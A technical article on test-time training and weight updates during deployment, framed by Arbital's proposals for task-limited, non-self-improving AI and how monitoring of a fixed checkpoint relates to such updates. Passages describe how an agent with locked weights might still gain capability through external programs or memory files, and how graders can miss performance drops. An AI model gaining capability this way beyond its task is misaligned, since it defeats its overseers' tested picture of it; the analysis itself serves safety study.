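# Test-time training and continual weight updates in task-limited AI systems

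## What a ban on self-improvement asks, and what a weight update is

Test-time training means changing some of an AI model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its outputs, while the model is in use. With most models, developers freeze the weights after training and serve the same file to every user. Some systems keep learning, either temporarily, for one problem or document, or permanently, from experience. They raise a difficulty for an older proposal in AI safety, which is to build powerful systems that do bounded tasks, stop, and do not make themselves more capable along the way. It is unclear whether a ban on self-improvement also rules out learning during a task.

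### Bounded tasks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked on the proposal in the mid-2010s, largely on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with a large section on AI alignment. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities across most domains, that follows a series of human orders. Each order is limited enough to complete with a bounded amount of effort. The opposite is a "sovereign", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that pursues long-term goals in the world by itself. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) gave the example of a system told to paint all cars pink, which should do so without turning everything it could ever reach into pink cars.

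Arbital gives several reasons why the order-taking kind might be easier to make safe. It can ask its users questions before and during a job. Describing a safe way to do one job is probably simpler than describing everything humans value. And it does not have to be as powerful as possible, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. On this last point, Arbital claims only that builders could in principle limit a task-limited system's power to what the job needs, provided they solve the safety problems that come with doing so. The system would not automatically refrain from self-improvement, so its builders would have to design in a ban as an extra rule.

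Even the word "bounded" takes some care. In Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an enchanted broomstick has to fill a cauldron by 1pm. Its utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full and 0 otherwise, so no outcome beats a full cauldron. But a broomstick that maximizes expected utility is maximizing the *probability* that the cauldron is full, and that probability never quite reaches 1, since a camera or a memory chip might be faulty. Another bucket takes it from, say, 0.999 to 0.9995, so the buckets keep coming and the workshop floods. The repair is a threshold: accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, carry it out and stop. (A threshold alone still permits a flood. It just removes the reason for one.)

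Arbital adds that a system with a bounded goal may still contain an unbounded subprocess, such as one that tries to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible". A learning routine could easily be another. Even if the system's task is only to fill a cauldron, a routine that trains until the model cannot get any better is open-ended, unlike one that trains for a minute and halts. The same idea appears in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a list of design principles for a limited AI that Yudkowsky wrote as part of a work of fiction. Such a system uses "for" loops, which run a set number of times, and no "while" loops, which run until some condition holds. It also learns only what it needs to understand its task. The list doesn't mention self-improvement, and read literally, it permits learning that is short and on topic.

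According to Arbital's *Limited AGI*, even a system with a small job has an incentive to become more capable, because more cognitive power helps with almost any goal. Arbital calls this tendency instrumentally convergent and says the incentive turns up "all over the place", so designers have to remove it everywhere. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) that the tendency is weaker, because an AI able to improve itself would have the same reasons to fear a more capable system that humans have, even if that system were its own improved version. If that is right, capable agents might need less restraining than Arbital supposes. The disagreement doesn't affect updates that an operator's script runs on a schedule, as many do today, because the AI's preferences play no part in them.

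### The known-algorithm agent

Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* (KANSI) gives the clearest version of the rule against self-improvement. In a KANSI design, people build the first decisively powerful AI from algorithms they understand, and the AI does not extensively modify itself. Its advantage over rivals would come from another source, such as a very large computing cluster. People would continuously monitor its processes and the problems it was working on.

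The ban is meant to keep the running system the same as the one people studied, so that monitors know which algorithms they are looking at. According to Arbital, this should make several hard problems much simpler. One is reflective stability, the problem of whether an agent that rewrites itself keeps its goals and safeguards. Another is ontology identification, the problem of connecting a goal such as "fill the cauldron" to the concepts the system uses to represent the world. Limiting dangerous capabilities should also become easier.

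Arbital acknowledges that a KANSI project gives up whatever capability self-improvement would have brought, and that nobody knows how much that is or at what stage it would arrive. If the amount is large, a more reckless project overtakes it, and possibly no reasonable amount of effort or coordination could prevent that. Arbital gives this as one of several reasons MIRI did not confine its research to such designs.

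Good intentions do not guarantee the property either. Arbital's example is the pocket calculator. Humans cannot modify their own brain functions, but they wanted to do arithmetic differently from how they do it by default, so they built calculators from materials in their environment. An agent with locked weights might do something similar with a program, a notebook or a second model. According to Arbital, catching this could take constant supervision, which would still miss some cases.

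The definition is vague about how much change is too much. It rules out "extensive" self-modification, and the page on task-directed AGI lets known-algorithm systems be "very weakly self-modifying", with algorithms and representations that are *mostly* known and *mostly* stable. Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano have also disputed whether self-modification is a distinct category. Judging how much test-time training modifies a system requires some idea of what a weight update does.

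### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters or weights. *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, on the blog Cold Takes, explains them with a much smaller formula, the straight line y = ax + b. Here the parameters are a and b, and each choice of values (a = 24.578 and b = 3.87, for instance) gives a different model. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on some data. For the line, it is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the true y and the predicted y. A short calculation can find the best values for two parameters directly, but no such calculation exists for a network with billions of them, so training has to search for good values in small steps.

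One step of the search is a gradient step:

θ' = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the full set of weights and L(θ) is the loss. The gradient, ∇L(θ), has one entry per weight, which measures how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Subtracting the gradient moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, sets how far the weights move.

With a = 2 and b = 1, the line predicts 7 for a single training example, x = 3 and y = 10, so the loss is 3² = 9. The gradient is −18 for a and −6 for b. With η = 0.01, the step gives a = 2.18 and b = 1.06, which moves the prediction to 7.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76. With η = 0.2, the same formula overshoots, moving the prediction to 19 and raising the loss to 81.

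Even the small step makes the model worse at another point. At x = 1, where the correct value is y = 3, the model predicted exactly 3 before the step and predicts 3.24 after it. The formula does nothing to preserve predictions that the training example doesn't cover. In a large network, which uses the same weights for many purposes, this is how learning one thing can damage another.

A language model's loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Any text therefore contains its own right answers, which makes it practical to train the model on a user's document as soon as it arrives, without anyone labelling examples.

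Does a step like this count as self-modification? One participant in the discussion beneath the KANSI page granted that a network undergoing gradient descent could be described as "improving itself", but argued that this does not change the algorithm so much that people stop understanding what is going on. The argument is stronger for the update rule, which is one line long and stays the same throughout, than for the billions of numbers the rule adjusts, which people could not understand just by reading them even before the update. Another participant raised the difficult case of an agent that keeps finding better features, the patterns it uses to represent its data, and trains itself on those until it perhaps reaches general intelligence. People would know the agent's algorithm the whole time, but its representations would keep changing.

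### Adapters and checkpoints

An update does not have to change the whole network. An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train while the main model stays frozen, so removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), pairs each chosen table of weights W with a correction. The correction is the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, meaning that B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, B and A together hold only 262,144, about 1.6 percent as many.

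Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, used rank-32 adapters of this kind so that an agent could specialize to one setting while the base model stayed unchanged for everyone else. Adapters are also light enough to train during a job. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, updated them during live agent episodes, using up to 1.9 times the normal resources. Success rose by as much as 5.0 percentage points on a benchmark of simulated household tasks, and Wang and colleagues think the updates mainly kept the agent from losing existing competence during a long episode. It is unclear whether that counts as self-improvement, since the agent ends up better than it would have been without the updates but not obviously better than it was at the start.

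A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. It makes it possible to reset the model, which means restoring the earlier weights once a problem or input is finished. People also run their tests on checkpoints. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists what a released checkpoint accumulates: a benchmark report, a review by testers who try to make the model misbehave, integration tests, and increasingly a sign-off from an outside body. All of these apply to one exact set of weights, and a single gradient step produces a different set. These checks are a concrete counterpart, in ordinary software practice, to the monitoring that KANSI relies on.

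### Text in a prompt, and numbers in a network

A model's behaviour depends on its weights θ and its context c, the text it is given when it answers. A system can carry experience forward through either one, so it can appear to learn without changing its weights. For example, someone may paste a fact into the prompt, or the software around the model may keep a memory file and copy parts of it into later prompts. In both cases θ stays the same.

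*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training facts into a model's weights with supplying them in its prompt. In the training condition, twenty facts arrive one at a time, and after each one, training changes the weights from θᵢ₋₁ to θᵢ. The test question then comes without the fact, so anything the model has learned must be in the weights. In the comparison condition, the original model, θ₀, gets the fact and the question together in its prompt. The two systems could give identical answers. An operator can remove a fact from the prompt by deleting a sentence, but removing it from the weights requires restoring a checkpoint from before the fact arrived, which also discards every fact learned since. Some architectures sit in between, with designated "fast weights" that change as the model reads an input.

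Text takes up room in a finite context window and adds computation every time the model reads it. Weights store experience without using the context window, but updating them takes a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can hurt performance on another.

Mirtaheri and colleagues measured how much each route contributes. They gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings: fixing bugs in one code library, operating a suite of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repairing database queries. Within each setting, the tasks came one after another. The researchers scored sixteen attempts at each task before the agent could learn from it, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks. The frozen model with no memory succeeded 28.8 percent of the time. Training an adapter with reinforcement learning, which makes better-scoring attempts more likely,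 raised this to 37.0 percent. Replaying records of past attempts in the prompt, with the weights frozen, raised it to 49.4 percent. The best combination of the two reached 51.6 percent.

These were short runs with one small model, and in the longest run, the 44 database tasks, the adapter did very slightly better than replay (33.1 against 32.7 percent). Still, on these figures, a rule that bans weight updates but ignores memory files would allow the larger of the two sources of improvement. If the ban is meant to keep a system from growing more capable, it cannot cover only weight updates.

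### Four questions for comparing mechanisms

The ban also cannot mean "no self-improvement" in the sense researchers now use. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) say a system improves itself whenever it helps to produce a better version of itself *or of its own outputs*. By that definition, a model that rereads its draft and corrects an error is improving itself, and hardly anyone would want to forbid that. The survey sorts methods by what the system improves and who validates the improvement, and sorts methods used during deployment by how long their effects last. Adding who starts the process gives four questions to ask about any mechanism: what changes, how long the change lasts, who starts it, and who checks it.

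A self-improving system may change a prompt, a memory file, an adapter, a set of fast weights or the entire network. It may also change the standard by which it judges its own progress, and Chen and colleagues treat this as the important distinction. Bounded self-refinement works against a fixed external standard and tends to converge, while an open-ended process also rewrites the standard and so has no external constraint.

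It is better to ask how long a change lasts than whether it persists. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats persistence as the defining feature of learning after deployment, yet its examples include fast weights that compress the earlier part of a single input. In Chen and colleagues' account, corrected outputs disappear at the end of an episode, test-time updates last for a session, and changes to the software around the model accumulate indefinitely. A persistent update, which stays in place for later tasks and users, is a much bigger departure from the tested checkpoint than one that a reset erases a minute later.

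An engineer can order an update, a fixed program can run one after every input, or the system itself can decide to make one. The arithmetic of the gradient step may be identical in all three cases, but only the third is a self-initiated update, and it is the closest to Arbital's calculator.

A system that updates its own weights can be checked at two points, and it can easily have one check without the other. A verifier is a program or rule that scores a proposed answer, and a release gate tests the updated model before anyone uses it. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, an automatic grader scored every attempt, but the new weights went straight into the next round. One of their training methods had the model imitate the predictions it made when it could also see a successful attempt or the grader's feedback. Used alone, this method lowered the success rate on the app tasks from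 57.7 to 44.8 percent. Although the grader ran throughout, only a comparison with the frozen model revealed the drop.

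## Training briefly on one test problem, then resetting

The shortest-lived weight updates last for a single problem. A program trains the model on that problem for a few seconds or minutes, records the model's answer, and restores the original weights before the next problem.

### Dynamic evaluation and rotated photographs

Language modelling had a version of this, called dynamic evaluation, before the name "test-time training" existed. Ben Krause and colleagues developed it in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017). The model keeps taking gradient steps on the text it has just read. This works because texts repeat themselves. An unusual surname in the first paragraph will probably turn up again, and after a gradient step on it the model gives it a higher probability. The gains were large on the models of the time but only moderate on Transformers, the architecture behind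 today's language models. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) suggests that this is because Transformers already pick up more of the repetition without these updates.

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the name "test-time training" for a method that helps image classifiers handle pictures unlike their training data. A test image has no label, so the classifier can't train on naming the object in it. Instead, a program rotates the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network trains on predicting the angle. Because the program sets the rotation, the correct answer is available without a human label.

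Their network is shaped like a Y, with shared lower layers and two branches above them. One branch names the object, and the other predicts the image's rotation angle. Both branches learn together during ordinary training. At test time, the program makes randomly cropped and mirrored copies of one image and takes ten gradient steps on the rotation loss, which changes the shared layers. The network names the object using the changed layers, and then the program discards the changes.

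This cut the error rate from 16.7 to 15.9 percent on CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs that other researchers had collected to imitate a standard test set. The gain is small, but Sun and colleagues report that no earlier method had improved an existing model on those photographs. They also tried a version without the reset, in which training on each image starts from the weights left by the previous one. On images with heavy noise, blur or fog, this version often beat the frozen network by more than 10 percentage points. So when successive images have something in common, such as fog, resetting discards what the model has already learned about it.

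It is not obvious why practice with angles should help a network recognize a dog. Write l_s for the rotation loss and l_m for the loss on naming the object. One gradient step on the rotation loss changes the other loss by approximately

l_m(θ − η∇l_s) ≈ l_m(θ) − η⟨∇l_m, ∇l_s⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, a small step lowers both losses, but if it is negative, getting better at predicting angles makes the network worse at recognizing objects. Sun and colleagues proved this for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, then checked it on their real network, whose losses are not convex. Across 75 test sets, the correlation between the inner product and the improvement was 0.93. Calculating ∇l_m requires the true label, so nobody can check the condition for a test image before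 taking the step.

### One ARC puzzle, step by step

The training data can be much closer to the real task when a problem comes with worked examples. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, used such examples from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each ARC puzzle has two to seven demonstrations, which are pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the input into the output. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

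Before test-time training, Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned the base models on synthetic puzzles. Some of these came from programs that make variations on ARC's training puzzles, and others came from new programs that GPT-4 wrote. Test-time training then ran separately for each test puzzle.

Suppose a puzzle has three demonstrations, A, B and C. The program hides A's output, gives the model B and C in full, and has the model predict the missing output. The program can then check the prediction against the hidden output. Holding out each demonstration in turn gives three practice tasks, or six if the two visible demonstrations are shown in both orders.

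The program then flips and rotates the grids. Turning every grid in a practice task by 90 degrees creates a new task with its own consistent rule. Three rotations, two mirror flips and a diagonal flip, together with the original, give seven versions of each task, so six tasks become 42. The full list of 20 transformations, which also includes shifts, enlargements and mirrored tilings, brings the total to 21 × 6 = 126. Shuffling the colours could produce many times more, so Akyürek and colleagues capped the set at 250 examples per puzzle.

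The program then trains a LoRA adapter for this puzzle alone, with two passes over the practice set. The loss covers the held-out answer and the later demonstrations. In a task that shows B, then C, then asks for A's output, the model also has to predict C's output from B.

The adapted model answers the test question in several rotated and flipped versions of the puzzle, with two orderings of the demonstrations for each. The program undoes the rotations and flips in the answers, then votes in two rounds. The first round keeps the three most common answers within each version, and the second selects the two most common among those as the two attempts. The program then discards the adapter and uses a new one for the next puzzle.

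A fixed script starts this process and its length is limited, so it is closer to a "for" loop than to open-ended self-improvement. The reset does not undo anything the system did outside its weights. Nothing tests the adapted model before it answers. The vote only measures whether the model's answers agree with one another, which they can do even when they follow a wrong rule.

### How much the practice adds

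Akyürek and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and tested a small, 1-billion-parameter model on 80 of the puzzles.

| Version | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| No loss on the demonstrations | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Practice on single input-output pairs, without other demonstrations in view | 18 |
| No flips, rotations or other transformations | 13 |
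| No test-time training | 5 |

The paper labels the totals as percentages, but it equates a drop of 11 puzzles with 38 percent, which is only correct if 29 is a number of puzzles. Most of the benefit depends on how the program builds the practice tasks. A gradient step on the raw demonstrations helps much less than a step on tasks that look like the final question.

The often-quoted sixfold gain comes from this small model. On the full public validation set of 400 puzzles, training and voting together raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3 to 47.1 percent, about two and a half times as high. Starting from a stronger base model, which another group had built for a system called BARC, raised the score to 53.0 percent. Adding BARC's program synthesis component, which searches for a short program that reproduces the demonstrations and runs it on the new grid, raised it to 61.9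 percent according to the paper's text, or 62.8 according to its results table. The average human scored 60.2 percent.

On a hidden set of puzzles, the combined system scored 47.5 percent. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that the hidden puzzles differ more from the training data than the public ones do. They also acknowledge that the base models may have seen the public puzzles during pretraining, and that they used the 80 puzzles in the table to choose settings such as the learning rate.

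The method also helped on tasks without grids, with no preliminary fine-tuning. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly text-based tasks, accuracy with ten examples per task rose from 50.5 percent with a frozen model to 57.8 percent. Twelve tasks improved by at least 2 points, with bracket matching among the largest gains, but accuracy on evaluating Boolean expressions fell from 85.7 to 80.4 percent. On this benchmark, a single adapter for all the tasks did better than separate ones, probably because many of the tasks are similar and their written instructions distinguish them.

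*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of that year's contest on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC, scored 24.03 percent at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, building on an earlier entry that used test-time training. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, four teams had scored above the 85 percent target in the results of December 4, 2026, with Yi-Chia Chen's system first at 91.25 percent. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning as well as adaptation at test time.

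The same model can also make large gains without per-problem weight updates. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with interactive environments that have no stated rules. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on it in the standard set-up and 100 percent with software that carries the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

### Learning from questions that have no answers attached

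Most requests to a language model come without demonstrations. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, train on the question alone, by lowering the model's uncertainty about it. Their measure is perplexity:

P(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens))

Here T is the number of tokens in the question x. A model that gives every token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20. The method, TLM, trains an adapter to lower perplexity on incoming questions, in the hope that learning to predict questions about farming, for example, also helps the model predict the answers. It skips questions with a perplexity below about 20, which the model already predicts well, and gives more weight to questions with higher perplexity.

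This is the rotation trick with the question in place of the rotated image, and it depends on the same condition. The gradient for predicting the question must not point against the gradient for predicting the answer. Hu and colleagues could check this because they had the answers, and the condition held in 98.75 percent of 400 batches. Each batch contained 50 question-answer pairs, so the figure is weaker evidence about any single question.

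The method raised Llama 3 8B's score for overlap with reference answers from 0.245 to 0.321 in geography and from 0.127 to 0.237 in medicine. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76.1 to 80.7 percent. Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored higher on GSM8K, improved only from 83.8 to 84.2 percent.

TLM accumulates changes in one adapter over the whole test set, so it is not strictly a per-problem method. When Hu and colleagues had the model answer questions as they arrived and updated it after every 100, its medicine score reached only 0.134, although its agriculture score was higher than in the main experiment. The adapter seems to learn a field's vocabulary and style, and a single question contains very little of either, so resetting the weights after every question would probably lose much of the benefit.

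### Where it breaks

A self-made objective can be easy to satisfy without learning anything useful. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, test-time training raised accuracy on dogs in video frames from 15.5 to 21.6 percent but did not improve accuracy on airplanes. Many of the airplane images had black margins on two sides, which revealed how the image had been rotated. Others showed a plane against empty sky, where even a person often can't tell which way is up.

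An objective can also do damage. Hu and colleagues compared TLM with Tent, an older method that trains a model to be more confident in its own predictions. A model can become more confident without becoming any more correct, and with Tent the medicine score of Llama 3 8B fell from 0.127 to 0.011. (These updates also accumulated without a reset, which gives mistakes more room to build up.)

Worked examples provide a more trustworthy objective, but there may be too few of them. An ARC puzzle with two demonstrations yields only two practice tasks before transformations, each with a single example from which to infer the rule. Flips and recolourings add variety but can't resolve an ambiguity that all the demonstrations share. A problem with no worked examples needs another signal, such as an automatic score.

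Small differences in procedure can also change the result considerably. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), the same pretrained model scored from 3.33 to 6.67 percent on ARC-AGI-2, depending on details such as how long part of the network stayed frozen. The adapted models solved none of the ten puzzles held out for checking. Ten puzzles are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result shows how hard it can be to tell in advance whether an update procedure works.

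The operator also has to repeat the training computation for every problem. Even plain dynamic evaluation takes more than three times as much computation as ordinary use, according to Zahirnia, Golpayegani and colleagues (2025) in *ETT*. Akyürek and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one data-centre GPU for 100 puzzles, or roughly seven minutes each. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) reduced training to 51 seconds per puzzle on a consumer graphics card, with 64 gradient steps, after 98 GPU-hours of initial training.

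Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, trained two small networks, VARC and TRM, under matched conditions on the original ARC puzzles, with a reset after each puzzle. Showing the network about twenty times as many practice examples improved the score in every comparison, typically by 5 or 6 percentage points. For VARC, this increased the time per puzzle from around two minutes to about half an hour. Limiting training time therefore limits what such a system can do, at least over this range.

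### New ability, or better access to an old one?

The gradient steps may produce these gains by bringing out an ability to solve the puzzle that the frozen model already has, as a good hint might, or by building a new one.

Several results favour the view that test-time training gives access to abilities the network already has. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), which describes a leading entry in the 2024 ARC contest, found that extensive training on ARC puzzles remained "indispensable" for the best results with test-time fine-tuning. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck describe an experiment with a system called Embed-TTT, which adjusts only a task token, a short list of numbers that identifies the puzzle to the network. This was enough to solve a significant share of the puzzles. Because every other weight is frozen, the token can do little more than select and combine operations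 the network has already learned.

Brief training on one problem can also create a skill, and the best evidence for this comes from removing the earlier training altogether. When Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck trained VARC from scratch on each puzzle, it solved 35.5 percent of them, compared with 40.0 percent for the best pretrained version. An untrained network has no hidden skill to bring out, so training on the one puzzle must have produced the ability, with help from the network's design and the choice of transformations. TRM depended far more on pretraining, solving 19.6 percent from scratch and 37.5 percent after pretraining. These results come from single runs of small, specialized networks.

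The question is more open for large language models. It seems more likely that most of the gain comes from better access to abilities the model already has, since it has already learned so much and a few hundred practice examples add little. Researchers could test this fairly directly by sampling the frozen model thousands of times on the puzzles it solves only after training. If the correct grid appears far more often than chance would predict, the ability was already there. If it never appears, that suggests training added a new ability, though a better prompt might still have produced the correct grid without training.

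How people should test a task-limited system depends on whether updating gives the model access to ability it already has or creates new ability. The 8-billion-parameter model would have scored 18.3 percent if testers had run only the frozen checkpoint, but the deployed system could reach 47.1 percent. If the ability is already there, testers might find it by prompting the frozen model more skilfully. If it is new, they have to run the update procedure itself, using problems and an amount of computation similar to what the system will have in use.

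## Using weights as working memory for a long input

Some models train on a text while they process it, using part of their weights as working memory, which the surrounding software clears when the text ends. The purpose is to reduce the computation and memory that long texts require. A Transformer normally keeps track of earlier text through attention. It turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. When a new token arrives, the model compares its query with the keys of all the earlier tokens and adds up their values, counting the best matches most. It therefore has to store a key and a value for every token and go through all of them at every step. A step at token 100,000 takes a hundred times as many comparisons as one at token 1,000, and the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

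Sliding-window attention avoids this by looking back only a few thousand tokens, but it loses everything earlier. Recurrent networks carry a fixed-size summary from one token to the next. With fast weights, the summary is a small model that learns from the text by gradient steps.

### A memory with one weight

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, write the rule as

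W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, W_t is the set of fast weights after that token, and ℓ is the loss. This is an ordinary gradient step, except that the model takes it while processing the input. In the most common version, the loss measures how badly the fast weights predict a token's value from its key. The "slow" weights, which stay fixed while the model processes the input, produce the keys, values and queries. To look something up, the model feeds a query into the fast weights in place of a key and uses the value they predict.

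The smallest possible memory has one weight, w, and predicts v as wk. With the loss ½(wk − v)², the gradient is (wk − v)k. Suppose the text contains the pair k = 1, v = 2, the learning rate is 0.5, and w starts at 0. The gradient is −2, so w rises to 1. If the same pair appears again, the gradient is −1 and w rises to 1.5. A query of 1 now returns 1.5, fairly close to the correct 2. At the end of the text, the program resets w to 0, so nothing carries over to the next text.

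A single weight can store very little. If the pair k = 2, v = 2 arrives while w is 1.5, the prediction is 3, the gradient is 2, and w falls to 0.5. The query of 1 then returns 0.5, so learning the new pair has largely erased the old one. Real systems use millions of fast weights, which makes this interference less severe but does not eliminate it.

### The same computation as attention

In a real model, W is a table and k and v are lists. The gradient of ½‖Wk − v‖² is (Wk − v)kᵀ, where multiplying a list by kᵀ makes a table containing every product of an entry of the first list with an entry of k. Now suppose the program calculates every gradient at W = 0 instead of at the current weights. The term Wk disappears, each gradient is simply −vkᵀ, and after t tokens the memory is a sum of value and key products:

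W_t = η Σ v_s k_sᵀ

The sum runs over the tokens s = 1 to t. Reading the memory with a query q gives

W_t q = η Σ v_s (k_s · q)

The inner product k_s · q measures how well the key of token s matches the query. The output is therefore a sum of the earlier values, each weighted by its match, as in attention. Standard attention also applies a softmax, which makes the match scores positive and makes them add up to 1. This formula omits the softmax, so it is unnormalised linear attention. The model doesn't need to store the individual keys and values, because the table W already contains the sum of their outer products.

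Sun, Li and colleagues proved this equivalence for a memory that starts at zero. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) had already traced linear attention to systems from the early 1990s in which one network updated another's weights by adding such products.

The two rules give different results once the gradients use the current weights. In the one-weight example, linear attention adds 1 at every repetition, so w goes to 1, 2, 3 and so on. The original rule goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approaches 2, because it subtracts what the memory already predicts. Schlag and colleagues replaced the plain sum with a correction of this kind, called a delta rule, partly because a sum runs out of capacity, as a table with d columns can keep at most d keys completely separate. When Sun, Li and colleagues refreshed the weights used for the gradients every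 16 tokens, instead of once per 2,048-token text, a small model's perplexity fell from 14.05 to 12.35. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) tabulates a family of rules built from the same products.

People can therefore describe the same computation as changing "weights" or as updating "state", the usual term for what a recurrent network carries forward. Sun, Li and colleagues call W "merely a hidden state, not a parameter", although their method trains it by gradient descent. The open models Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8, which most people would call frozen, use a delta-rule memory called Gated DeltaNet in three of every four blocks. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, added gradient steps to several open models as they read books. Loss fell by 5 to 8 percent in models with ordinary attention but by less than 1 percent in the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models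 tested, probably because their built-in memory already did most of what the added steps do. A rule against changing weights would thus cover different systems depending on which description its drafters meant.

### TTT-E2E: training the starting point

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) trains the fast weights directly on the error in predicting the next token, as in dynamic evaluation, instead of on a separate task of predicting values from keys. Sliding-window attention covers the last 8K tokens (K means 1,024 here), and the model takes a gradient step after each batch of 1K tokens. The window has to be at least as long as the batch, since otherwise tokens would leave the window before the weights could learn from them.

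The method trains the model in two loops. In the inner loop, the model goes through a text, predicting each batch of tokens and then updating its fast weights on that batch. The outer loop, which runs only during development, adjusts the starting weights to lower the inner loop's average prediction loss over many texts. This trains the starting weights to predict well after a few updates, rather than before any, as in ordinary training. In a toy model without attention, updating ordinarily trained weights barely helped, but updating weights trained with both loops brought performance close to that of full attention.

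The models had between 125 million and 3 billion parameters, and the largest was trained on 164 billion tokens. At every length from 8K to 128K, the 3-billion-parameter model predicted text slightly better than a comparable Transformer with full attention, and at 128K it processed the input 2.7 times as fast. The memory had to be large enough to keep up with full attention as texts got longer. In a 24-layer model, updating only the last one or three layers was not enough, but updating the last six was.

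Only part of TTT-E2E's advantage comes from learning during use. It already predicts better than full attention in the first 1K tokens, before its first gradient step. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because its starting weights only need to suit the beginning of the text, since later updates will adapt them to the rest. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) also notes the early advantage, and estimates that at 8K TTT-E2E holds about 51.6 percent more data in memory per text than the Transformer it is compared with. Long texts provide stronger evidence for the updates. At 128K, a model with only the sliding window has the worst loss of all the designs tested, and adding TTT-E2E to it gives the best.

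### In-Place TTT: reusing an existing matrix

TTT-E2E requires training a model with the updates in mind. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, add fast weights to models that already exist. Each block of a Transformer contains a small network called an MLP, which ends in a table of weights, the projection matrix W_down. In selected layers, In-Place TTT treats W_down as the fast weights and freezes the two other tables in the MLP. It handles the text in chunks, and 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best. For each chunk, the model first computes its output with the current W_down and then updates it:

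W_down ← W_down + ηV̂ᵀZ

Z contains the inputs to W_down, which act as keys. V̂ contains the targets, which a trained filter builds from the tokens that come next in the chunk. Basing a target on the next token helps because, when the same key appears later, the memory favours the token that followed it the first time.

The loss here is the negative inner product of prediction and target, and its gradient does not depend on the current value of W_down. The update is therefore exactly the sum of value and key products derived above, added to the knowledge W_down already holds from pretraining. This independence also makes the method fast, because the program can calculate the updates for all chunks in parallel and then add them in order.

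Feng and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B about 35 billion tokens of further training, with and without In-Place TTT, and tested both versions on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks on long texts. The version with In-Place TTT scored 78.7 percent at 64K tokens, compared with 74.3 without it. It also scored higher at 128K (77.0 compared with 74.8) and at 256K (43.9 compared with 41.7), which was longer than any text in training. At 4K it scored slightly lower, 96.1 compared with 96.6. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B gained 2.1 and 2.7 points at 64K. These gains are modest but consistent, and the comparison is fair because both versions had the same extra training. However, the models kept their full attention, so the fast weights improved performance on long texts without removing the computing demands they were meant to avoid.

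### Large-chunk training

Frequent small updates use graphics processors inefficiently. A chip that updates a memory every 16 tokens can do at most 16 arithmetic operations for each byte of weights it fetches, while an H100 needs about 290 to run at full speed. *Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) reports that earlier systems often used less than 5 percent of a chip's capacity. The paper's method, LaCT, updates the fast weights once per chunk of 2,048 to 1 million tokens and uses up to 70 percent. It also allows a much larger memory, with fast weights making up as much as 40 percent of the model's parameters, compared with 0.1 to 5 percent in previous methods.

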